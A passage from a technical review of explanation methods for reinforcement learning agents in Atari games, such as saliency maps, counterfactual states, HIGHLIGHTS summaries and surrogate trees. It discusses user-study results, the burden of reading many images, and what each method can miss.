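People were confident in nearly half of their answers about SARFA maps, but those confident answers were no better than guesses. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video. The ratings for understanding were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although it led to about half as many correct answers. They gave the lowest rating to the expected rewards, which came second in accuracy.

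People who spent longer on the questions were only slightly more accurate. The correlation between a person's total time and accuracy was 0.325, so time accounts for about 11% of the variation in accuracy between people. On individual questions, the time taken for correct and wrong answers differed significantly only with the description of the next action, where correct answers took longer (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues ran four such tests, so this result could easily be due to chance.

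People's opinions have also been misleading about which methods help them. In Huber and colleagues' study, the control group understood the agents least but was more satisfied than the group with the older counterfactual method (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5, p = 0.004). The people with GANterfactual-RL understood the agents best, but they were no more satisfied than the control group and probably less so. Some complained about visual artefacts in the generated frames. In Olson and colleagues' study, all 60 participants said the explanation was useful, including the 30 who saw nearest real frames and became worse at finding the flawed agent. A developer who chose between these methods by how much people liked them could easily pick the wrong one.

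### Why flaws are easier to see than goals

In both successful tests of flaw detection, each flaw was tied to a particular place on the screen, which pictures show well. A bright patch on a heatmap over pixels that play no part in the game is conspicuous even to someone who can't interpret the rest of the map. Huber and colleagues point out that the motionless ship in the flawed agent's counterfactual states is enough to show that the agent ignores it. A person only needs to notice what stays the same, not understand why the agent made any particular move. It therefore matters less that many of the generated frames fail to change the agent's action.

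To identify a strategy, a person has to know how an object affects the agent as well as whether it does. For example, ghosts matter both to a Pac-Man agent that runs away from them and to one that hunts them. The participants in the flaw studies also had a much easier question because they were comparing two agents. In the Space Invaders study, they even knew that one agent was defective and had a list of four possible faults. An analyst who receives a single agent doesn't have this help.

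Many faults in an agent do not correspond to any part of the screen. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, list several that they plan to build into agents on purpose. In one, an agent searches a small grid for treasures worth 10 points or 1 point, but its discount factor is 0.3 when it should be 0.99. The agent therefore values a large treasure four moves away at 10 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08, less than the 0.3 it expects from a small treasure one move away. With the correct discount factor, the values would be about 9.6 and 0.99. A saliency map might be dark over the large treasure, as if the agent could not see it, and an analyst could waste a lot of time checking the agent's input.

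People learn even less about an agent's goals from pictures of one decision, because different goals often lead to the same move. An agent that wants to survive and one that wants to eat dots will both turn away from a nearby ghost. Suppose that in a certain frame an agent turns left with probability 0.5 if its goal is survival, 0.4 under each of two other goals, and 0.3 under a fourth. If all four goals are equally likely beforehand, seeing the agent turn left raises the probability of survival being its goal from 25% to only 31%. Seeing it turn left at ten independent moments with the same probabilities would raise it to 82%. Successive moves in a real game are far from independent, so a short video provides less evidence than this, but the calculation shows why watching an agent for a while is more informative than a detailed picture of a single move.

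Gyevnar and Towers see a similar problem with asking people to predict an agent's next action. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so a person could understand hundreds of individual decisions and still miss the overall plan. As a compromise between the next action and the final goal, they suggest asking about sub-goals, such as which bridge the agent is trying to reach. But there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would have to label sub-goals by hand.

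It is also unclear which method is best for finding faults. Rachum and colleagues observe that none of the flaw-finding studies they review compares explanation methods on a controlled set of faults. For example, Olson and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual on a single flaw, and Greydanus and colleagues compared saliency maps only with plain videos. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark in which an AI coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair it. The repaired agent's performance is the method's score, and a run without any explanation method is the baseline. Using AI in place of human developers would make it practical to test many methods on many faults, though a method that helps a language model may not help a person. As of August 2026, they had published the design but no results.

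## Why the volume of images burdens the analyst

Participants in most of these studies saw only a few moments of play, which the experimenters had chosen. An analyst without that help starts with every image the method can produce.

### An illustrative count

Greydanus and colleagues used episodes of 2,000 frames for their saliency videos. If an agent makes one decision per frame, a policy map and a value map for every frame of such an episode make 4,000 maps. If the agent has six actions, as in Space Invaders, a counterfactual state for each of the five actions it rejects in each frame adds 10,000 images.

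Generating counterfactual images takes much less time than reading them. Huber and colleagues measured an average of 0.011 seconds per image for GANterfactual-RL, so 10,000 images take about 110 seconds to generate. A person who looked at each one for five seconds would need nearly 14 hours.

Images from one episode are seldom enough to understand an agent. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three episodes, and they also compared copies of their agents from five points in training, from untrained to fully trained. An analyst choosing between two agents has to review a full set of images for each.

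| What the analyst examines | Maps | Counterfactual images | Time to generate the counterfactuals | Time to read them at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One episode | 4,000 | 10,000 | 2 minutes | 14 hours |
| Three episodes | 12,000 | 30,000 | 6 minutes | 42 hours |
| Three episodes at five points in training | 60,000 | 150,000 | 28 minutes | 208 hours |
| The same for two agents | 120,000 | 300,000 | 55 minutes | 417 hours |

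The last row comes to more than ten working weeks, before the analyst has looked at a single saliency map.

The count is too high in some respects. Successive frames are nearly identical, so nobody would study each one, and the maps can run as a video that lasts a little over two minutes at fifteen frames a second. If an agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, there are a quarter as many decisions. A program can also discard the counterfactual states that fail to change the action, but even for the agent on which GANterfactual-RL did best, with a validity of 0.70, this leaves 7,000 images and almost ten hours of reading. Unlike the maps, these images don't form a natural video, because each frame has five alternatives that each change something different.

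In other respects the count is too low. Five seconds is an assumption, and researchers have measured much longer times for whole tasks. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, people with explanations took an average of 3.55 minutes per scenario. That time covers watching a video and writing an answer as well as looking at images, but at that rate 2,000 decisions would take 118 hours.

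The problem also arises outside Atari. In the strategy game that Anderson and colleagues built, the agent chose among four actions, and its expected reward for each action had six parts. For each part, they made a separate saliency map for each of five properties of the objects on screen, giving up to 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 maps for one decision.

### Choosing and seeing

The hours in the table cover only the time spent looking at images. An analyst has to choose what to look at, perceive what an image shows, turn that into a claim about the agent, and check the claim.

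Choosing frames is difficult because the analyst can't know which ones are informative before seeing them. Olson and colleagues chose frames based on the entropy, or evenness, of the agent's action probabilities, and required the chosen frames to be more than ten time steps apart. Without this gap, the chosen frames could have bunched together, because their flawed agent's entropy was very low at the start of a game and rose later.

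They also chose the alternative action for each frame instead of letting participants explore, because people need guidance about which alternatives are useful. They acknowledge that this reduces the variety of what participants see and may give them a less complete understanding of the agent. Such a rule saves the analyst time but also determines in advance which faults the analyst can find.

The alternative is to look at everything and pick out what seems interesting, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their videos. Three episodes contain 6,000 frames, and their paper uses six to illustrate the strategies of the strong agents. A reader can't judge from those six how typical they are.

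Small differences are hard to see even when they are highlighted. In one of Olson and colleagues' Seaquest examples the change involves a torpedo, and they admit that its highlight is imperceptible at the printed size. Their 30 participants saw the original frame, the highlights and the changed frame side by side, and could click on the original to replay the preceding steps. Each participant rated 20 of these explanations. The most common answer was that they had relied mostly on the highlights, but they gave it in only 204 of the 600 ratings (34%). Most of the time they were comparing several pictures, which is slower than looking at one.

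Flicker is another problem when agents are shown on video. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people short videos of Pac-Man agents, about half of them with saliency maps laid over the game in green. People in pilot studies complained that the videos flickered, partly because the Atari game doesn't draw every object in every frame. The researchers merged each frame with the one before it and made each map change gradually into the next. This reduced the flicker but added artefacts, such as red pellets showing through blue ghosts.

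Some participants in the main study had trouble following the green areas, even though they could pause the videos and each video contained at most 105 of the 10,000 steps recorded for an agent, or about 14 seconds of play. Huber, Weitz and colleagues concluded that saliency maps on video overwhelm people with a lot of information in a short time and make them more likely to miss something crucial. Playing the 4,000 maps as a video would save hours of reading, but the analyst might take in very little.

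### Interpreting and checking

After seeing a bright patch, the analyst still has to interpret it, for example by deciding whether the agent is fleeing a bright ghost or hunting it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that it is often hard to infer from a saliency map how the highlighted information affects the agent's decisions, especially for laypeople.

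In pilot studies by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, some people mistook widely spread attention for a sign of a good agent because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. In the main study, even among participants who saw the green highlighting, fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about an agent's strategy mentioned it. Most referred to how the agent played. People may skip an image that takes too much effort to interpret.

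AI training probably helps people use saliency maps. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw saliency maps on carefully chosen moments picked the better agent in an average of 2.5 of 3 comparisons, while those who saw the same moments without maps did so in 1.6. But these groups had four and five people, so the difference could easily be chance.

Different readers also make different claims. A coder who sorted about 400 short descriptions of the three Pac-Man agents found 67 distinct ideas in them. The maps can't settle these differences because, as Atrey and colleagues explain, saliency methods don't formalise concepts such as "aiming" or provide a way to compare an agent's behaviour in those terms. An analyst who wants a dependable interpretation may need a second person to read the same images, which doubles the reading time.

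Checking a claim is separate work from looking at more images. It takes a controlled intervention in the game and enough play to measure the result. Researchers mostly skip this step. For example, nobody had tested 43 of the 46 published claims.

### What faster generation changes

A rough formula separates the costs that depend on the number of images from those that don't:

total time = N(g + r) + K(i + v)

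Here N is the number of images, g is the time to generate one, and r is the time to choose and look at one. K is the number of claims the analyst makes, i is the time to work out a claim, and v is the time to check it.

For one episode, N is 10,000, g is 0.011 seconds and r is 5 seconds, so the first part takes 13.9 hours, of which generation is about 0.2%. Suppose the analyst ends up with five claims, and each takes half an hour to work out and eight hours to test. The second part then takes 42.5 hours. The figures for the claims are guesses, but with them the total is about 56 hours, and instant generation would save less than two minutes of it.

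Generating the images did not always take such a small share of the time. Huber and colleagues timed the method of Olson and colleagues on the normal Space Invaders agent and found that it took an average of 6.18 seconds per image, or about 17 hours for 10,000 images, which is longer than it takes to read them. The time varied enormously, and the averages on the other four agents were between 0.02 and 0.57 seconds. GANterfactual-RL removed that delay, and reading the images became the slow part of the process.

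A faster generator doesn't reduce i or v, because working out a claim depends on the analyst's knowledge of the game, and checking it depends on designing and running an experiment. It could even increase K, because an analyst who looks through more images will notice more apparent patterns, some of them accidental, and each needs its own test.

### Evidence of overload

The most direct evidence comes from preliminary experiments by Olson and colleagues. Participants who could return to the individual examples or rewatch the videos before giving their final answer were "overwhelmed with data". In the final study, the researchers removed that option and showed participants only a table and chart of their own earlier answers. Participants had to click a button to reveal each part. Several said that the chart influenced their decision most.

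The material consisted of only 20 explanations of three pictures each, plus two videos, compared with the 10,000 counterfactual images from a single episode. However, Olson and colleagues don't say how many people took part in the preliminary experiments or how they recognised that someone was overwhelmed.

Huber and colleagues showed participants five states per agent and one counterfactual state for each, because they feared that more would cause too much cognitive load. With three agents, each person saw 15 counterfactual states. A full set would have had 60, because the Pac-Man agents had four alternatives in every state. Participants still weren't more satisfied than the control group. Huber and colleagues suggest the effort of interpreting the images, visual artefacts and the way they presented the explanations as possible reasons. They didn't measure cognitive load, so they can't tell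 these reasons apart.

Anderson and colleagues recorded how long people took, and calculated how long those with both saliency maps and reward bars should have taken if each kind of explanation simply added its own delay. For example, if people without explanations took 60 seconds, and maps added 20 and bars 30, people with both should have taken 110. The group with both took longer than expected at all 14 decision points. One participant called it "confusing all around to figure out the main factor". The paper gives no statistical test of the timing, but the pattern suggests that combining explanations takes extra time, probably because people have to reconcile them. If so, multiplying the number of images by a fixed five seconds underestimates the work for anyone who uses maps and counterfactual states together.

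Other timing results show no such effect. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, the control group took 3.68 minutes per scenario, slightly but not significantly longer than the group with explanations, and the paper concludes that the explanations added neither cognitive load nor processing time. But with standard deviations of about three minutes, a modest increase would have been hard to detect, and people can work harder without taking longer. Huber, Weitz and colleagues found no obvious differences in time or pauses between people who saw saliency maps and people who didn't. Both studies gave people a small, prepared set of material, so at most they show that a few explanations needn't slow people down.

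### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured how long a person needs to read one saliency map or counterfactual state from an Atari agent, or to review a whole episode of them. How people's accuracy changes with the number of images is also unmeasured, so we don't know whether people who see 50 images do better or worse than people who see ten.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should measure the load an explanation places on its users. They note that asking users about it gives only a partial measure, and propose the time taken to answer a question as a proxy. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) studies workload directly by showing people descriptions of a reward function that vary in complexity. However, its tasks involve navigating a grid and judging colours rather than interpreting images of an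 agent's decisions.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sorts more than 250 papers by what each method explains and how. An analyst can use these categories to find methods that answer a particular question, but not to estimate how long each method's explanations take to read.

### When a few images are enough

The volume matters much less when a fault is large and constant, like the one that left the ship motionless in all of the flawed Space Invaders agent's counterfactual states. Suppose a normal agent's counterfactual states leave the ship in place 30% of the time. Three such images in a row would then occur by chance about 3% of the time, and ten in a row about six times in a million. Ten images were plenty to reveal this fault, provided that people knew to look at the ship. Volume also mattered less for the agents that read hint pixels, because the bright patch at the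 top of the screen was visible in short videos.

A small sample of frames is likely to miss a rare fault. If a fault shows in one frame out of 200, ten frames chosen at random have only a 5% chance of including it, and the analyst would need about 600 for a 95% chance. Some behaviour, such as the switch to "tunneling mode" in Breakout, shows only across successive frames.

An analyst who receives a new agent doesn't know what kind of fault it has, if any. Ten random frames without a visible problem rule out a fault that shows in every frame, but at the usual 95% confidence level, a fault could still show in a quarter of all frames.

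## Ways to reduce what the analyst must read

An analyst who can't study every image can study a few well-chosen moments, use a program to condense the images into numbers, or replace them with something shorter, such as a decision tree or a paragraph of text. Each method saves time by discarding information, which may include evidence of the agent's fault.

### Selecting moments by what is at stake

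The best-known way to select moments is HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. It builds a policy summary from short clips of the agent's play, and it scores the importance of each state as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The score is high when the agent expects a bad choice to greatly reduce its future reward. In an empty corridor in Pac-Man, every move leads to about the same future reward, so the score is low.

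The analyst sets a budget of k clips. The algorithm fills the summary with the first states it processes, then replaces the least important one whenever a new state scores higher. Each selected state is shown with its neighbours, so the viewer can see what led to the decision and what followed. In the original experiments, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues summarise, the algorithm selected 5 clips of 40 states each from 50 simulated games. It skipped the 50 states after each selected one, which kept the clips from overlapping.

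A summary that selects states only by importance may show the same kind of event several times. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS with a diversity rule, compares the importance of each new state only with that of the most similar state already in the summary. A less important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state scores higher.

Suppose the budget is two clips and a Pac-Man agent meets four states in this order:

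| State | Q left | Q right | Q up | Q down | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ghost close on the left | 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B: empty corridor | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| C: ghost close on the left again | 1 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| D: next to a power pill | 14 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

HIGHLIGHTS starts with A and B. C replaces B because it scores higher, but D is left out because it scores lower than both A and C, so the summary shows two escapes from a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also starts with A and B, but C replaces A, which it most resembles. D has no ghost nearby, so it most resembles B and replaces it. This summary shows one escape and one power pill.

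Amir and Amir tested both versions on three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. In two experiments, with 40 and 48 people, participants watched summaries and chose the better of two agents. They chose correctly more often with either version than with clips from random moments or from the start of play. The diversity rule helped further, mainly in the hardest comparison. Huber, Weitz and colleagues are inconsistent about which pair that was.

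Huber, Weitz and colleagues changed the importance score for the Atari version of the game, which has nine actions instead of four. Some of these actions are interchangeable, since moving up and to the left often has the same effect as moving left. The researchers found that two of their three agents strongly avoided certain actions. Such agents learn little about the actions they avoid, and the Q-values of those actions can be arbitrarily low. The gap between the best and worst Q-values is then a poor measure of how much the choice of action matters, so the researchers used the gap between the best and second-best instead.

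Under the new score, D becomes the most important state in the table, and the two escapes no longer stand out because three of the four moves are about equally safe. The new score could also miss a crucial moment in which two interchangeable actions are both good. If left is worth 50, up-left 49.9 and every other action 5, the original score is at least 44.9 but the new one is 0.1. This is less of a problem if the agent has learned to ignore one of the two interchangeable actions.

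An actor-critic agent has no Q-values, but an experimenter can estimate them by trying each action in the emulator. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this by adding the reward for an action to the expected value of the next state. In its Pac-Man tests, the states with the largest gaps between these estimates had Pac-Man right next to food or fairly close to a ghost he was hunting. The paper says such states give people an idea of what a policy does but aren't necessarily good examples of the states an agent should aim for. A viewer may see a plan succeed without seeing the steps that led to it.

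An analyst choosing between two agents can also skip the states where both would take the same action. *I Don't Think So* (2021) selects the states where two agents disagree and shows the states before and after each one.

### Selecting moments by uncertainty or frequency

Olson and colleagues selected their frames by the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

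ξ(s) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

N is the number of actions. If an agent gives four actions a probability of 0.25 each, ξ is 1. If it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, ξ is about 0.12. A high value may mean that the agent needs more training in that situation or that the choice doesn't matter. An importance score based on Q-values would be low in the second case.

Sequeira and Gervasio also select states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, and states whose value is a local maximum (no possible next state is better) or a local minimum (no possible next state is worse). Another rule finds the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent recovers from a bad situation.

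They tested these rules on the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach lily pads. They trained one agent with well-tuned settings and a second that reacted to cars from too far away and was overly cautious. A third lost 10,000 points for falling into the river, instead of the usual 200, and never tried to cross it. On average, the agents reached levels 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0, respectively.

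The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw summaries from six of eleven selection rules, and most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. The participants, who believed the players were human, rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers then compared the differences between the three agents' ratings with the differences in the levels the agents had reached and the lives they had lost. In the table, 0 means the ratings matched the agents' real differences and 1 means they were as far off as possible.

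| Moments shown | Error on level reached | Error on need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Value maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Value minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Agent certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Agent uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent states | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of every type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One path from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

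Each figure depends on the average ratings of only three agents, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that a rule can work well for one question and badly for another. Frequent states gave people an accurate idea of the levels but a very poor one of who needed help, and infrequent states did the opposite. Showing both kinds worked for both questions.

Showing people one clip of every type did not work, and they were least confident in their answers after watching these clips. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused them, and that the rare and uncertain situations in half of the clips made the agents look worse than they were. People were most confident, and fairly accurate, after watching a single path from a minimum to a maximum.

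No rule helped people understand the agent that avoided the river, and they thought it needed practice everywhere. But the researchers measured how much practice an agent needed in each region by counting its deaths there. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and the researchers would have marked a participant wrong for correctly saying that it needed practice in the river.

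### Selected moments with saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues compared the benefits of selecting moments and adding saliency maps. Their three Pac-Man agents learned from different rewards: the normal score, eating power pills only, and the normal score with a large penalty for being caught by a ghost. They recorded 10,000 steps per agent and made summaries of five clips, each with a central state and the ten states before and after it.

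One group of participants saw clips around random states, and another saw clips selected by a modified version of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This algorithm ranked all the recorded states by importance and went down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in a clip. Two more groups saw the same two kinds of clips with saliency maps overlaid in green. The researchers made ten sets of random clips so that the result would not depend on one unusual sample, and they hid the game's score from viewers.

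For each agent, participants described its strategy in writing and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained a point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong object. Then they compared the agents in pairs and chose which of the two should play on their behalf. A participant who guessed would get 1.5 of the three comparisons right on average.

| Clips | Object score, all three agents | Correct comparisons, out of 3 | Satisfaction in the strategy task, 1 to 5 |
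|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 1.63 | 3.17 |
| Random, with maps | 0.73 | 1.95 | 3.12 |
| Selected | 2.50 | 2.10 | 3.63 |
| Selected, with maps | 2.55 | 2.13 | 3.52 |

Selecting the clips helped people identify the important objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also helped them choose the better agent, but the difference was significant only without maps (p = 0.014, versus 0.18 with maps). People were more satisfied with the selected clips in the strategy task.

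Adding maps did not significantly improve any measure. The researchers tested only whether maps helped, and for object choice with random clips, p was 0.965. Testing for harm instead would give about 0.035, so the maps probably made people who saw random clips worse at picking objects. Perhaps a map of an unremarkable moment highlights things that have little to do with the agent's strategy.

Maps may have helped in two cases. With random clips, the number of correct comparisons was 1.95 with maps and 1.63 without (p = 0.062). With selected clips, the score for the written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mostly because more people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But the study tested many such differences, so one or both results could easily be due to chance.

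The study tested only one kind of map, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows the strongest contributor through most of the convolutional layers. When the researchers randomised the agent's weights, they found that the maps did not sufficiently reflect the fully connected layers, where the network chooses between actions. People therefore couldn't learn much from the maps about why the agent chose one action instead of another. A map tied to the chosen action might do better. SARFA maps are of this kind, but in the study by Towers and colleagues they did not help people identify an agent's goal.

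Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out that researchers who test saliency maps usually choose the states themselves. This choice could affect the results as much as the maps do.

### Selected moments with reward bars

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues repeated the design with reward bars in place of saliency maps. The bars show how much of a Q-value comes from each type of reward. Because the bars take time to read, participants who were given them saw still images of the central states instead of clips.

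The study used a driving simulator, with 127 participants after screening, and Ms. Pac-Man, with 159. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it prioritized neither, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Reward bars improved people's answers in both environments, however the states were selected (p < 0.02 in the driving simulator and p < 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). Using HIGHLIGHTS to select states helped only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002), and it gave no significant average improvement to people who already had the bars. In the saliency study, by contrast, the selection of states mattered and the explanation of each state mostly didn't.

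The question being asked probably accounts for much of the difference. A bar chart of the rewards an agent expects shows almost directly which rewards it prefers, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited their task too well. Bars would probably be much less useful for finding out that an agent can't see its own ship.

When an agent's preferences were close, people seemed to benefit from both the bars and the selection of states. For a driving agent that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars on selected states answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars on random states, 26% for selected clips alone and 18% for random clips. For a Pac-Man agent with a slight preference for blue ghosts over ordinary pills, the figures were 31%, 20%, 30% and 12%, in the same order. None of the Pac-Man scores is better than guessing,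 so the combined method's advantage there meant little.

The bars also require an agent with a separate Q-value output for each type of reward, so an analyst who wants them for an existing agent usually has to train a new agent, as with built-in attention.

### What a selection can miss

Five clips of 21 states cover about 1% of 10,000 steps. A rare failure appears in the summary only if its importance score is among the highest. That score depends on the agent's own estimates, and an agent that doesn't recognise a danger expects about the same reward from every action, so the score is low just before the agent fails. The partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents of Greydanus and colleagues, whose saliency maps were dark over the ghosts, might well have had this problem. Selecting moments by game events, such as the loss of a life, avoids it.

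*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that generates states in which the agent gives a particular action a high Q-value, so it does not depend on what happened during the recorded play. The analyst checks whether the action makes sense in those states.

Viewers also draw conclusions that go beyond the clips. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing the agent's overall performance next to the clips, and a short note on why the program chose them. A person who knows that an agent usually does well will interpret a clip of a failure differently from someone who sees only the clip.

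### Measuring each object's share of the map

A program can also read the saliency maps and report only the totals. The study of relevance during training by Beylier and colleagues relies on such a measure, which they call a hierarchical-attention profile. Someone first labels the objects in a fixed set of 50 frames. For each frame, the program uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find the units in the network's last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the output. It then traces each of these units back to the pixels and adds up the relevance that falls on each object:

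h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(o)

Rₖ is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₖ(o) is the share of that relevance that falls on object o. If two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives 0.5 of the first unit's relevance and 0.1 of the second's, the ball's score for that frame is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. In Breakout, the final profile has four numbers, one each for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display.

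Researchers can use profiles to compare far more agents than they could by eye. Beylier and colleagues used 40 agents in each of four Atari games to test whether agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. Their measure of separation is 0 if the algorithm makes no difference and 1 if the groups are completely separate. It was 0.80 in Pong, 0.90 in Breakout, 0.88 in Space Invaders and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. Each result had p = 0.01, the lowest value possible in a test with 99 random shuffles.

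Profiles can also show when something changes during training. In Breakout, the DQN agents began to rely on the bricks again unusually early, at about the time their scores levelled off at around 200, half of what the other algorithms reached. Beylier and colleagues partly attribute this renewed reliance to replay buffers, which store the past experience that value-based agents learn from.

The profile covers only labelled objects. For Ms. Pac-Man, the list contains the player, the ghosts, the fruit, the remaining lives and the score, but no pellets or power pills. An agent that focuses heavily on power pills might therefore have an unremarkable profile. Every frame must also contain all the listed objects without overlap, which excludes the moment when a ghost catches the player.

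Averaging also hides rare events. If the oxygen bar in Seaquest receives half of the relevance in 2% of frames and none in the rest, its average share is 1%. Large objects may also receive more relevance because they cover more pixels. This size effect matters less when researchers compare several agents on the same frames, but it makes a single agent's profile harder to interpret.

### Comparing agents with human players

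A program can also score a whole map by how closely it matches where people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained PPO agents on six Atari games and used the blur method to make saliency maps for 100 frames per game. To compare these maps with human gaze on frames that no person had played, they trained a network on the Atari-HEAD recordings to predict where people look. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real human gaze on recordings held out from training.

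The researchers measured the correlation between the agent's map and the predicted gaze, as well as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is high when the agent's map is dark where people look. If people look only at the ball, a map that puts half of its brightness on the ball and half on the score has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas one that puts 1% on the ball has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. The researchers wanted a measure that is lenient about extra bright areas because people also keep track of things without looking at them.

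The correlation between the agents' saliency maps and human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. The maps probably correlated with gaze before training because untrained networks already respond to conspicuous features. The similarity rose along with the agents' scores (average correlation 0.813), but any two quantities that rise during training tend to be correlated. A comparison of agents trained with six other algorithms is better evidence because it doesn't follow agents over time. In that comparison, agents with more human-like maps tended to score higher (average correlation 0.631 in five games).

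The maps also changed with the discount factor. They were most human-like at 0.9, and agents trained with this value beat those trained with the usual 0.99 by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms. Pac-Man. In a Breakout example, the agent trained with 0.9 relied mainly on the ball, while the one trained with 0.9999 relied on the display of remaining lives.

The study's analysis of failures is its most useful part for an analyst. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps for these frames were less human-like than usual, and one did not highlight an enemy that people would look at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man map highlighted a nearby ghost, where people would also look, but the agent ran into the ghost anyway.

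Guo and colleagues conclude that some failures come from missing the relevant objects and others from choosing badly despite having found them. If so, a program could sort hundreds of failures into these two groups, and the analyst would need to study only a few from each. But frames from just before a death usually have an enemy close to the player, which may attract both human gaze and the agent's saliency. The maps could then look more human-like even if the agent understood the situation no better. The blur method is also a weak guide to the choice of action.

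The comparison works badly for an agent that succeeds by playing unlike a human, such as the pinball agent that nudged the table. A low score is a reason to look at a frame, and Guo and colleagues recommend using it to find hypotheses to test by experiment.

### Replacing the agent with a simpler model

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) builds surrogates for Rainbow agents.

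The program first turns each frame into a list of objects. It treats the most common colour as the background and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into an object, such as a ball or a paddle. It records each object's position and calculates its velocity from its movement since the previous frame. Nobody has to label the objects, but the program splits a sprite with several colours into several objects and merges touching sprites of the same colour into one.

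The researchers then recorded 25 games per agent, each starting with a different number of idle moves, and trained a decision tree to predict the agent's action from the list of sprites. For individual decisions, they used Shapley values to measure how much each feature moved the tree's prediction away from its average. The table shows how often the tree correctly predicted the agent's action in four of the games, on data not used for training.

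| Game | Normal play (%) | With sticky actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 93.5 | 84.6 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 85.6 |
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 73.9 |

Sticky actions make play more varied. The drop of 7 to 14 points suggests that some of the accuracy in normal play came from the recorded games being similar to one another.

At fifteen decisions a second, a tree with 92.3% accuracy still makes more than one error a second on average. If the errors were independent, the tree would match the agent for a full second only about 30% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't show which moves the tree gets wrong. A tree could predict every routine move, miss the few that decide the game, and still have high accuracy. An analyst would learn the wrong strategy from it.

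A surrogate can also predict the agent's action for the wrong reason. A tree with access only to the ball and the paddle might imitate one of the hint-reading agents of Greydanus and colleagues fairly well, and would wrongly suggest that the agent was following the ball. The analyst needs to test the surrogate in altered games where following the ball and reading the hints would lead to different actions.

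Sieusahai and Guzdial built their trees with a software library's default settings, which don't limit a tree's size. A large tree may be too long to read, and the analyst would then have to go through decisions one at a time again. The researchers measured how well the surrogates imitate the agents. Based on earlier work on other surrogates, they expect that people would find these surrogates satisfying and trust the agents more.

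Another kind of simple model is a finite-state machine derived from an agent with a recurrent memory. It is a diagram of a few internal states and the moves between them. Sequeira and Gervasio note that such a diagram can reveal, for example, cycles in the agent's behaviour, but that it is hard to tell what each state means.

### Describing the agent in words

Before large language models, researchers generated descriptions of agents mostly by filling in templates. One system for robots matches a person's question to a template, finds the relevant states and combines them into a sentence. Another tells people how likely the best action is to lead to highly rewarding states. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that many of these systems need a lot of hand-written knowledge about the task, and their explanations can be long and unsuitable for people without technical training.

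*From Actions to Words* (2025) summarizes a whole policy in text instead of clips. It calls these summaries abstractive because they describe patterns in new words. HIGHLIGHTS, the baseline in its user study, instead extracts pieces of the original behavior. A written summary can describe a habit that the agent shows in thousands of states, while a viewer of five clips has to guess which parts are typical.

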